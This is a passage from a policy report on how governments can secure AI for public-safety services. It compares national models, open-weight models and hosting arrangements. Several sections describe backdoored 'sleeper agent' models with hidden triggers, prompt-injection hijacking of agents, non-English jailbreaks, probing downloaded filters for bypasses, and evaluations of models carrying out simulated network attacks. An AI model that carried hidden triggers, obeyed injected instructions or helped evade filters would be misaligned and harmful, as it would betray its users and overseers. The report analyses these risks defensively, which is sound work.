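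The second evaluation, in August 2026, showed how far the teams were from the target. These are their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. The Korean scores come from The Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026) and the others from Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026).

| Model | Score | Share of the top score |
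|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 63 | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62 | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 | 61 | 97% |
| Motif 3 (Motif Technologies) | 47 | 75% |
| Solar Open 2 (Upstage) | 37 | 59% |
| A.X K2 (SK Telecom) | 35 | 56% |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 (LG AI Research) | 31 | 49% |

Money Today put the 95% target at 57 points, but it would be about 60 if measured against the top model. The ministry eliminated Motif despite its lead, apparently because users found its model less useful, and kept the other three. Model size didn't determine the ranking. Ahn and Seo (2026) report in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지* that A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, which is more than twice as many as Motif 3 has.

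By late September the government had spent 200 billion won on its sovereign model project and was considering a new approach, according to Herald Economy's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 ‘독파모’…프런티어 AI 개편 논란* (2026). It now plans to invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) in a separate programme to compete with the leading Chinese open models, and companies must match the money. Of the government's money, 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 Nvidia chips, according to Nam's *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026). The new programme should start in March 2027, a month after the sovereign model project chooses two finalists. Lee's *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026) reports that it is unclear how the government will divide the work between the two programmes.

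India's government made a similar choice on a smaller scale in April 2025, when it selected the start-up Sarvam to build a national model.

In July 2026 the European Commission's translation department released the EU Institutional LLM, which it made by training Mixtral 8x7B, a model from the French company Mistral, further on the EU's own professionally translated documents. The new model beat the original in every language on a test of EU texts, and the Commission already uses it to summarise documents, according to Slator (2026). The Commission offers it under Apache 2.0, but only to organisations based in the EU. Mixtral came out in December 2023, so a closed vendor would probably have retired it by now. Because the Commission has the weights, it can keep using the model for as long as it likes, though newer models have long overtaken it.

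Cohere, a Canadian company, is trying to serve several countries. In April 2026 it announced a deal to acquire Germany's Aleph Alpha, two months after the Canadian and German governments agreed to cooperate on AI. The deal values the combined company at around $20 billion. It also shows a weakness of relying on a national company, since a foreign one can buy it. A German agency that held Aleph Alpha's weights on its own computers could keep using them, but a Canadian company would control later versions.

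### Local training on foreign weights in Singapore

AI Singapore, a state-funded research programme, adapts other countries' open-weight models to Southeast Asian languages under the name SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages In One Network). In 2025 it built its newest model on Alibaba's weights instead of Meta's, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). Alibaba had trained that model, Qwen3-32B, on 36 trillion tokens, and its collaboration with AI Singapore added 100 billion more in Southeast Asian languages, less than 0.3% of the original amount. The adapted model ranked first among open models under 200 billion parameters on SEA-HELM, a regional benchmark that AI Singapore helps to run.

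The May 2026 version of SEA-LION has 27 billion parameters and an MIT licence, which permits almost any use. AI Singapore made it by training Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B to imitate a much larger Alibaba model on regional texts. This method, called distillation, costs far less than training from scratch. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* warns that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and that nobody tested it against jailbreaks. An agency that used it in a public chatbot would have to add its own safeguards and test them.

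SEA-LION meets the definition's requirements for running and changing the model, since Singapore can download the weights and train them further. It meets the inspection requirement less well because Alibaba doesn't publish Qwen's full training data. Singapore also can't produce a successor from scratch if foreign companies stop releasing their weights. AI Singapore has reduced that risk by building versions on four model families, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Apertus, according to GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*. It chose Apertus partly because researchers can find out exactly what data it was trained on.

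AI Singapore also relied on foreign companies for training. It trained a Gemma version on Google's cloud, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*, and Alibaba's cloud division gave technical help with the Qwen version. Losing such support would delay the next release but would not affect a copy that an agency already runs.

### British spending on chips and companies

Britain has no national model. The government told the House of Lords in June 2026 that it was investing £1.6 billion in sovereign AI, with £500 million going to British companies and £1.1 billion to a hardware plan. Up to £400 million of the hardware money is for buying new types of chips. The fund for British companies has invested in two model developers, Ineffable Intelligence and Cosine, but neither investment requires the developer to supply a model for public services.

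The government's framework sets out three options: own a technology, develop it with partners or access it. The spending suggests that ministers want to own part of the chip supply and are content to access the models. The AI Security Institute's early tests of American models fall somewhere between partnership and access.

Lord Tarassenko, the adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, argued in the same debate that the institute could lead a team to train a British model "for millions of pounds, not billions of dollars", using data from bodies such as the BBC and the Met Office. The minister agreed to consider the proposal. Tarassenko's estimate seems right for a modest model, since OpenEuroLLM trained one with a budget in the tens of millions of euros plus free computing time. South Korea's plans suggest that a model close to the frontier would cost billions.

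### The strategies compared

| Strategy and case | Public funding | Size and licence | Measured quality | Use by public bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train from scratch: Apertus | Public universities and supercomputer | 8 and 70 billion parameters; Apache 2.0 | Good at translation; behind similar open-weight models in reasoning | Translation in Ticino |
| Train from scratch: OpenEuroLLM | €37.4 million and 10 million processor hours | 9 billion; Apache 2.0 | Strong among open models tested in many languages | Not yet suitable without further training |
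| Back companies: South Korea | 200 billion won so far; 4.7 trillion won planned | Up to 688 billion | 49% to 75% of the top index score | Defence applications |
| Back companies: Mistral, through the European Commission's model | Commission staff and translations | Based on Mixtral 8x7B; Apache 2.0, EU organisations only | Better than Mixtral on EU texts | Document summaries |
| Adapt foreign weights: SEA-LION | Singapore's National Research Foundation | 27 billion; MIT | An earlier version led its size class on a regional benchmark | Help with migrant workers' legal disputes in Thailand |
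| Fund chips and companies: Britain | £1.6 billion | No national model | None to measure | Public services use foreign models |

Adapting foreign weights is the cheapest way to get a model that can work locally within months, while training from scratch gives the most control. South Korea's approach could in theory give both control and high performance, but it has cost the most and has so far missed its target.

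### Results in public safety

None of the uses in the table is an emergency line, a police system or a live safety filter. Ticino's migration office handles sensitive documents, but there is usually time to correct a poor translation. SK Telecom supplied an earlier model, A.X K1, for defence applications, but Money Today reported neither the tasks nor the results. The Korean evaluation included a test of safety and reliability in the Korean language and culture, as part of a benchmark worth 15 of the 100 points. The ministry didn't publish each model's score.

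General benchmarks, such as those for mathematics or coding, don't measure how often a model fails to recognize a stroke when the caller describes it in dialect. To find out, an agency would have to test the model on recorded calls and compare its errors with those of the dispatchers.

The most relevant measurements are of SEA-Guard, a family of safety filters from AI Singapore and its partners. Tasawong and colleagues built the two smaller filters on SEA-LION versions of Alibaba's Qwen and the largest on Google's Gemma 3. An agency can run all three on its own hardware. The scores below are the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision and recall across all cut-offs, and a perfect score is 100. The first three columns cover user messages and the last covers chatbot replies.

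| Filter | Everyday prompts, English | Everyday prompts, regional languages | Requests for content, regional languages | Replies, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-Guard-12B | 99.5 | 99.0 | 61.7 | 74.3 |
| SEA-Guard-4B | 99.3 | 98.8 | 61.2 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | 98.7 | 98.0 | 47.6 | 72.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 95.3 | 86.4 | 40.3 | Not tested |
| LionGuard 2 | 95.8 | 78.5 | 41.9 | 44.0 |
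| Google Model Armor | 86.6 | 75.6 | 33.8 | 64.2 |

Local training helped on these texts. The OpenAI and Google filters lost 9 to 11 points between English and the regional languages, while SEA-Guard lost half a point. But the best filter scored only 61.7 on requests for culturally sensitive content, where the harm is often implicit. Some of SEA-Guard's developers also made the benchmark, and the filters were tested on prepared texts rather than in a live service.

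SEA-Guard couldn't simply replace LionGuard 2 either. Its training covered Malay, Tamil and English but not Chinese or Singlish, and Singapore's chatbots need all five.

### The case for building

Advocates of national models first cite continuity of service. Gomez told Nolan that depending on one supplier creates a single point of failure, and that a government needs to "fully control" its critical AI. The argument is strong for any service that would stop without its model, but it doesn't require a domestically built model, since a foreign open-weight model on government hardware would also keep working after a cut-off. A national programme adds the ability to produce a successor, which matters over years.

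A second argument for regional models is that they may be harder to jailbreak in the region's languages. Developers do most safety training in English, so a common way to jailbreak a model is to make a harmful request in another language. Mark Pereira of AI Singapore told GovInsider that SEA-LION's knowledge of the region makes it more resistant to this. The SEA-Guard results support this claim for filters, but not yet for SEA-LION itself, because its developers didn't test it against such attacks.

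Local law gives governments another reason to use national or regional models. The Swiss developers of Apertus designed it with data protection rules and the EU's AI Act in mind. Rudi Belotti of Ticino's computing centre said the canton felt obliged to use ethical software, and chose Apertus partly because its training data was public. Public training data would also help a public body that had to defend its choice of model in court. The body would still have to test the model's decisions, because a model trained on lawful data can produce unfair results.

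British ministers hope that chips will give the country bargaining power, which is harder to assess. The earlier condition for giving in to a threat was *q* × *H* > *K*. A successful British chip would lower *q*, the probability that the home state carries out the threat, while a national model would lower *H*, the harm from a cut-off. The chip could protect many services at once if it ever became indispensable. But it would not help an ambulance service that had already lost access to its model, and the June order arose from a security concern that bargaining power might not have changed.

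### The cost of keeping up

A national model starts to become outdated as soon as its developers release it. The first version of Apertus came out in 2025, and version 2.0 is due in 2027. Magnolfi told Swissinfo that two years is "enormous" in this field. The Apertus team already uses a large share of Switzerland's public computing resources, and not everyone there agrees that it should.

The Korean and European projects have very unequal computing budgets. South Korea's 10,000 new chips could supply OpenEuroLLM's entire allocation of 10 million processor hours in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and each chip is much faster than those in Europe's older supercomputers. South Korea aims to compete with the leading Chinese open models, which are some months behind the best closed ones.

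About 83% of the Korean government's planned investment would pay for Nvidia chips. The United States could restrict exports of these chips, as it already does to China, and a programme that had to wait for the next generation would fall further behind. Upstage has begun to run its model on processors from FuriosaAI, a Korean company. This reduces dependence on Nvidia for services already in use, but the government's plan for training frontier models still relies on Nvidia.

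Gomez proposes that democracies pool their money behind a few companies. The United States and China hold 90% of the world's computing power, according to Epoch AI research figures cited by Nolan, so most countries couldn't build every layer alone. Pooling would make a competitive model more likely. Most of the partners would still rely on a foreign company, though perhaps one with fewer reasons to cut them off.

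### The risk of weaker protection

A sovereign model that makes more mistakes can harm people every day in order to protect them from a rare interruption. Suppose a foreign model helps dispatchers sort emergency calls and is unavailable for a share *u* of the year. With it, the service misses a share *m*_F of urgent calls, and without any model it misses *m*₀. Over the year it misses

*m* = (1 − *u*) × *m*_F + *u* × *m*₀

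Suppose the service misses 3% of urgent calls with the foreign model (*m*_F) and 10% without it (*m*₀), and that the model is suspended for 19 days every year, so that *u* is about 5.2%. The service then misses about 3.4% of urgent calls overall. A national model would have to do at least that well to be the safer choice, so it could be only slightly worse than the foreign one. If the national model missed 5%, the service would do better to keep the foreign model and use the national one during suspensions, which would lower the average to 3.1%.

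The result changes if the service can't work without a model. With *m*₀ at 100%, the average with the foreign model rises to about 8%, and a national model that missed 5% would be clearly safer. These figures are invented and leave out the risk of sending data abroad. But they suggest that most governments would get more protection from a national model as a fallback than as a full replacement, if they keep it tested and ready.

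### Whether public safety needs a frontier model

Supporters of national models reply that many safety tasks are narrow, and that a small model trained for one task can match a much larger general model. The evidence is good for filters. SEA-Guard's smallest version, with four billion parameters, scored within a point of the 12-billion version on users' messages and outscored the American commercial filters in the comparison. In GovTech's pilot, a fine-tuned LlamaGuard also did about as well in Singlish as the classifier that used OpenAI's embeddings. Ticino's small translation model beat larger ones after further training.

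All three results come from teams that were testing their own systems, but the results agree and have a plausible explanation. A filter has to sort texts into a few categories, and a government can collect thousands of examples of that task.

The evidence is weaker for models that answer the public's questions. Liip, a Swiss digital agency, tried Apertus in ZüriCityGPT, a tool that answers questions about the city of Zurich. Version 1.5 gave more useful answers than the first version and more often indicated when it lacked information. But Apertus was still behind commercial models in faithfulness, or whether the sources support every part of an answer. Liip hadn't used it in any client's project. Some errors came from the surrounding software, which in one case retrieved an outdated population figure, so a better model alone wouldn't have fixed them. If a chatbot gave unsupported advice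 during a flood, it could send someone down a closed road.

Cyber defence is the clearest exception, because defenders are racing attackers. Apertus is behind other open-weight models in programming and in tasks that require several independent steps, which both matter when searching software for flaws. A national cyber team would therefore probably want access to a frontier model even if its government had built a good model.

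Emergency triage falls between filtering and cyber defence in how capable a model it needs. A triage model chooses among a few levels of urgency, much as a filter chooses among a few categories, but it also has to follow a frightened caller who may leave out the most important symptom. A call centre could find out whether a national model is good enough for its own service by running it and a frontier model on the same recorded calls and having doctors judge which urgent cases each one missed.

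## Open-weight models on government hardware

A government can run a foreign company's open-weight model on its own computers. Once it has a copy, it no longer needs the company's cooperation, so it doesn't have to train its own model to have one that no vendor can withdraw.

### The five risks with a local copy

An agency that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware can keep using it after the developer stops supporting it, until the agency has tested a replacement. The agency should save the weights, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the prompt template and the serving software, because a newer version of any of these can change the output.

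The agency also avoids undisclosed changes, because only it can alter its files. It can compute a hash of all the files when it tests a filter, then check that the hash still matches before relying on the error rates from that test. Security patches to the serving software will change the hash, but the agency chooses when to install them and can test the patched system first.

When an agency runs an open-weight model on hardware it controls, callers' words don't go to the developer or its cloud partner, so neither can keep them or hand them to a court. If the agency instead rents servers from an American cloud company, US authorities can still order that company to produce any text it can read.

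An agency that hosts the model itself avoids per-token price increases, but it pays for computers and staff however few calls it handles. In the earlier break-even calculation, self-hosting was cheaper only for heavy use, and that calculation included just $60,000 for part of an engineer's time. Covering a service day and night, or 168 hours a week, takes about five full-time engineers after allowing for leave and illness, though they could divide their time between this and other systems.

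An order like the one of June 2026 could not stop the local copy from running. The developer's home country could still block newer weights, replacement chips and technical support, which would harm the service over years instead of minutes.

### What the agency takes on

The memory that a model's weights occupy, in gigabytes, is

*M* = *P* × *b* / 8

where *P* is the number of parameters in billions and *b* is the number of bits that store each one. At 8 bits, a safety filter with eight billion parameters takes 8 GB and fits on one inexpensive graphics card. The largest models need far more. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *亚马逊发布1.1万亿参数开源模型 称比Kimi K3更有性价比* (2026), and so takes 1,100 GB. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion, as Park (2026), in *Kimi K3’s Cyber Capabilities Are Real*, reported. Its weights would fill ten of Nvidia's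 288 GB B300 chips, before counting the memory for the text it is processing. A call centre that wanted a spare copy would have to buy everything twice.

Buying hardware is only part of running an open model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes a survey of 1,411 developers about the difficulties of using open models. Computing costs were the most common difficulty (27%), followed by security, privacy or compliance (26%), maintenance (24%), deployment (23%) and a lack of specialised support (22%). Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Mozilla promotes open-source software and surveyed developers of all kinds, so the figures are a rough guide to what an ambulance service would face. But they suggest that a public body is more likely to have trouble running a model than to find it insufficiently capable.

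When a hosted model fails at night, the vendor's engineers have to repair it for all their customers, but the developer of a downloaded model usually owes the agency nothing. An agency can pay a contractor to run the system, though the analyst firm theCUBE Research warns that outsourcing can "quietly re-open the door you just closed". The agency can limit its dependence on the contractor by keeping the weights, the tested configuration and the passwords itself, so that another contractor could take over.

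### Renting an open-weight model

Many companies host open-weight models and charge by the token. An agency that uses one of these companies again depends on an outside endpoint, although it has more alternatives than it would with a closed model.

| Risk | On the agency's own hardware | On another company's endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Retirement | The agency decides when to stop. | The host can drop the model, but another host may offer it. |
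| Change of price | Costs are mostly fixed. | The host sets the price, and competitors limit it. |
| Undisclosed change | The agency can check a hash. | The host can quantize or replace the model. |
| Foreign legal reach over data | The developer receives no data. | The host's home state can demand what the host holds. |
| Loss of access | An order can't stop the running copy. | The host can cut off access, but the agency can move. |

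Chauvin and colleagues found nearly all their suspected changes on endpoints of this kind. Prices can rise too. DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026, according to Mozilla. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had run short of computing capacity. Moonshot planned to publish the weights a week later, after which other companies could host the model.

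Renting can still be a sensible first step. If the agency downloads the weights and tests them at the precision its host uses, it can later move to another host without repeating all of its validation.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured in days how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, while Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 337 93 days earlier.

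| Measurement | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| Raschka, general ability, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (United States) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, general ability, January to May 2026 | Best available at the time | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity, October 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 (China) | 6 to 7 months |
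| AISI, cybersecurity, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (China) | 4 to 7 months |

The Epoch AI figures come from *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings. The last row comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

Common benchmarks may understate the gap between open-weight and closed models. Amazon (2026) published results for its model Ergo on DeepSWE, a widely used coding test, and on private tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of training. On DeepSWE, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9, Ergo 74.2 and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 71.3. On the private tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3, Ergo 65.4 and Kimi 58.6. If the private tasks are biased towards any model, it should be Amazon's own, so Ergo's 20-point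 deficit is quite strong evidence that closed models were still well ahead in practical software work.

The size of the gap also depends on the task. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.2, ran it on cloud servers under its own control, and compared it with American models. These are some of the scores in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026):

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Anthropic's Mythos Preview | Difference |
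|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 99.5 | 0.9 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 92.9 | 1.5 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 65.6 | 26.3 |
| Building working attacks on browser software (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 35.8 |

The first two tests are nearly too easy for both models, so they can't reveal much difference between them. Scores on the cyber tests still have room to rise. CAISI also turned off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would get less capability from those models than CAISI measured.

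### Why a lag matters for cyber defence

If only the newest model can find a certain flaw, a defender whose model is six months behind may not find it until an attacker has used it. A text filter can lag behind the newest model as long as the agency can accept its error rate, because a new closed model doesn't make the filter's existing decisions any worse.

People can use newer models to write better jailbreaks, so even a good filter needs to be tested regularly against new attacks. Defenders who use open-weight models lose less by lagging behind the frontier if their opponents use open-weight models too. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that freely available models had already closed the gap with the frontier. CAISI's scores contradict the strongest version of that claim, but many attackers don't need the best model.

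*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems without help once someone had directed it and given it access to the network. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. A government therefore needs to install updates faster, whichever model its own defenders use.

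One practical advantage of open weights for defenders is fewer refusals. GLM-5.2 never refused to continue in ten tasks that involved building attacks, while the classifier on Fable 5 sometimes blocks harmless coding requests. A cyber team could use an open-weight model for routine scanning and code too secret to send abroad, and a closed model where its extra ability is worth the exposure.

### How open-weight safety filters work

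Four well-known families of filters come from large AI companies. All are language models trained to judge text rather than continue a conversation.

| Filter | Parameters | What it judges against | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 and 4 (Meta) | 8 and 12 billion in the main versions | A list of hazards in the prompt | "Safe", or "unsafe" with hazard codes |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 2, 9 and 27 billion | One written policy at a time | "Yes" or "No", with a probability |
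| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 0.6, 4 and 8 billion | Fixed categories | Safe, controversial or unsafe |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | About 20 and 120 billion | Any policy the agency writes | A decision and the reasoning behind it |

Llama Guard receives the conversation and a numbered list of hazards, such as violent crime or self-harm. The probability that the first word of its output is "unsafe" can serve as a risk score. An agency can add a hazard to the list without retraining the model, but it should expect lower accuracy on a category the model wasn't trained on.

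ShieldGemma answers whether a text breaks a policy. If *z*ʸ and *z*ⁿ are the model's raw scores for "Yes" and "No", the probability of a violation is

*p* = exp(*z*ʸ) / (exp(*z*ʸ) + exp(*z*ⁿ))

With raw scores of 1.5 and 0.5, *p* is about 0.73. An agency with a cut-off of 0.7 would block the message, and one with a cut-off of 0.8 would let it through. Google trained ShieldGemma for four kinds of harm (sexual content, dangerous content, hate speech and harassment), and checking a message for all of them takes four questions.

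Qwen3Guard's middle label lets each service choose whether to block controversial messages. Alibaba also offers a streaming version, which checks a chatbot's reply token by token and can stop it mid-sentence. The other filters normally wait for a complete text, which delays the answer.

gpt-oss-safeguard suits an agency that has a written policy but no labelled examples. Staff can change the policy in the morning and use the new one the same day. The model is slower because it reasons before it decides. When OpenAI released it in October 2025, the company warned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples could still do better. GovTech already has a training set of that size, so Singapore would probably gain less from gpt-oss-safeguard than a country that is just starting.

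### Tests of the filters outside English

Independent test results are uneven. Meta trained Llama Guard 3 for eight languages, which include only one of Singapore's main languages, English. This helps explain the model's low scores on GovTech's benchmark. Alibaba says Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects. When Tasawong and colleagues tested it on everyday prompts, it was only slightly less accurate in other languages than in English, but it did much worse on requests for culturally sensitive content.

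English results can also be misleading. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open filters on 1,445 prompts. Qwen3Guard had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but it scored 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks and only 33.8% on new ones. The most likely explanation is that the filter had been trained on the public prompts or similar ones. An agency should therefore test a filter on messages from its own service that have never appeared online.

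Fine-tuning on local examples can fix much of the language problem, as GovTech's pilot with Llama Guard 3 showed. It also gives some protection against a weakness specific to open filters, which is that anyone can download the filter and try thousands of wordings on their own computer until one gets through. If the agency keeps its fine-tuned weights private, an attacker can't be sure that the same wording will work on the agency's version, although many attacks probably will.

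### Governments that already use open weights

Public bodies other than Ticino and the European Commission also use open weights. The French government's digital directorate, DINUM, offers open-weight models to other public bodies through a state service called Albert. Six national model projects, including ones in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland, began wholly or partly with weights from Mistral, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*.

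China has gone furthest in using open-weight models for routine administration. In February 2025, Chinese media reported that the Futian district of Shenzhen had introduced 70 digital assistants built on DeepSeek's models, whose tasks included emergency management. The reports gave no error rates, and the model was domestic, so Futian is weak evidence of how a foreign model would perform in an emergency service. These examples show that public bodies can run open-weight models, but not yet that an emergency line or a police force can run them day and night.

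### The argument over Chinese weights

*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) noted that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. By Raschka's measure, an agency that rules them out gives up about three months of general progress. Critics give several reasons for excluding Chinese models, some stronger than others.

**Hidden behaviour.** A developer could train a model to behave well until a trigger appears in its input. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison et al., 2024) demonstrated this with models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. An agency can't rule this out by testing either. If the trigger is any three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities (10,000³), and trying a thousand a second would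 take about 32 years.

That shows it is possible, but not that any Chinese company has done it. The closest evidence comes from the American security company CrowdStrike, which reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious flaws about 19% of the time. The rate rose to about 27% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of political training than a deliberate trap. CAISI tested GLM-5.2's abilities, safeguards and resistance to hijacking, but did not test for hidden triggers.

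The danger depends on what the model is used for. A model with no network connection can't send secrets to its developer, but if it filters messages, it could still let through any that contain the trigger. A second filter from an unrelated developer would usually catch those messages. A model that writes or repairs code for a national network is much riskier, since one planted flaw could survive long after the agency deletes the model. American weights could contain a trigger too, and customers of a closed model can't examine its weights.

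Some open-weight models have weak defences against hijacking when they are used as agents, which are models that can take actions such as reading email and running programs. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in the material the agent reads. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow such instructions. GLM-5.2 did much better the following year. None of 31 public attacks succeeded against it, though the American closed models held out longer against attacks that CAISI tailored to each model. The weakness therefore depends more on the particular model than on its country of origin.

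**Political slant.** NIST also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A British test in English would miss censorship that could affect a public chatbot answering in Chinese in Singapore. Political slant is much less likely to affect a triage model that judges chest pain. Qwen3Guard has a category for politically sensitive topics, so an agency that uses it should check which messages it puts in that category and decide whether to ignore the label.

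Running a Chinese model's weights locally sends no data to China, which is why the Czech ban on DeepSeek exempted local use. The remaining legal risk is mostly that of new rules at home or among allies. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of October 2026, the United States had not put Chinese open-weight developers on its main trade blacklist and was relying partly on procurement bans. An agency that shares systems with an American partner could have to replace a Chinese model even if its own country's law allowed it.

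A developer can't withdraw weights once others have copied them. This protects the agency's service, but the developer also can't fix a dangerous flaw in those copies. Users can also modify a model so that it stops refusing requests. *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems*, from the European think tank CFG, argues that uncritical adoption of Chinese weights replaces one dependency with another. An agency does depend on the developer for future versions, but the argument is overstated for a model it already holds.

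Together, these objections make a good case against giving a tested Chinese model unsupervised control of a cyber defence system, but not against using it as one of two text filters.

### Licences

A licence can restrict how an agency uses a model even when the developer can't access the agency's computers. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT cause few problems, and Apache 2.0 states that its permissions are irrevocable as long as the user keeps to its terms.

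Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama forbids using the models for the "operation of critical infrastructure", which could cover an emergency call system. Meta also doesn't license Llama 4's image-handling models, including Llama Guard 4, to companies based in the EU. Google's own licence for some Gemma models lets the company restrict uses that break its rules, "remotely or otherwise". Those terms apply to ShieldGemma and to the embedding model in LionGuard 2-lite. Google has no obvious way to switch off a copy on a government computer, but a public body can't comfortably run a service on software it has lost the right to use, so it makes sense for lawyers to read the licence before engineers fine-tune the model.

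### Whether new open weights will keep coming

Companies publish weights for commercial reasons, which can change. Meta appeared to be moving towards closed models in 2026, and *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* warned that many national projects might have to find another base. By December, Amazon's comparison of open-weight models included one called Muse Spark Open. Amazon had sold closed models for years before it released Ergo. Some companies also profit from other people's open models. Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* praises the control that weights give customers, and customers who run their own models often buy Nvidia's chips.

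Governments could cut off the supply of open weights more abruptly. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would ban exports of large models trained on the country's "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data". Access through endpoints would be exempt, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A foreign agency could therefore keep using a model through an endpoint even if it could no longer obtain the weights. The American order of June, by contrast, closed an endpoint.

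The draft would also simplify licensing for open-source exports and exempt anything already public. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, obtained permission within a week, according to an account linked to state television. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, after companies had begun to register exports. In August, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) had argued that Beijing wanted both openness and control and hadn't decided how to balance them. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), reads the draft as a demonstration that Beijing could stop the releases if it wished, and events since then are consistent with both readings.

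The United States debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 but decided against it, according to Mozilla. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle course in which developers open a model only as far as a risk assessment supports. Under this system, small filters would probably stay available while the models most useful for cyber defence became harder to get. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export rules would work poorly against weights already in circulation.

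If new open-weight releases stopped tomorrow, a state with a good filter would lose little for years, because it could keep training the old weights on fresh local examples of slang and jailbreaks. A cyber team would be affected sooner. By Raschka's method, a lag of 93 days would grow to 458 days after a year. The team would then have to pay for a closed model or rely on whichever country still published its weights. Europe could be one source. In Amazon's tests of software work, the open-weight Mistral Large 4 scored within two points of Claude Opus 4.8, the closed model that Anthropic's customers fell back on in June.

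## In-country hosting, contracts and fallback systems

A government that wants the strongest model for work such as cyber defence usually has to use a closed foreign one. It can still decide where the model runs, what the contract guarantees and what takes over when the model fails.

### Hosting a closed model inside the country

A regional endpoint gives the customer the least control. The vendor runs the model on its own computers but promises to process requests in the customer's country. In 2025 Google extended this promise to Gemini 2.5 Flash in Singapore, according to DataCenterNews Asia Pacific. GovTech then offered the model to agencies on its commercial cloud platform, as GovInsider's *Singapore government first in Asia to deploy agentic AI* reported.

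A vendor that hosts its model in-country can still retire it, alter it or raise its price, and the vendor's government can have an endpoint in Singapore closed as quickly as one in Virginia. A promise of in-country hosting also covers only the models the vendor chooses to run in that country. In Canada, it did not cover the replacements for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The customer gains more control if a domestic company operates the cloud. In France, S3NS, which the defence group Thales controls, runs a cloud built on Google's technology. Bleu, a joint venture of French telecoms and IT companies, does the same with Microsoft's. Both set out to meet SecNumCloud, France's highest standard for cloud security. Because the operator's staff control access to the systems, US authorities can't obtain the data just by sending an order to Google or Microsoft. EU residents run Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud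 separately from its other systems, but Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries, so Meinhardt and colleagues judge that it gives less protection from US jurisdiction than the French clouds do.

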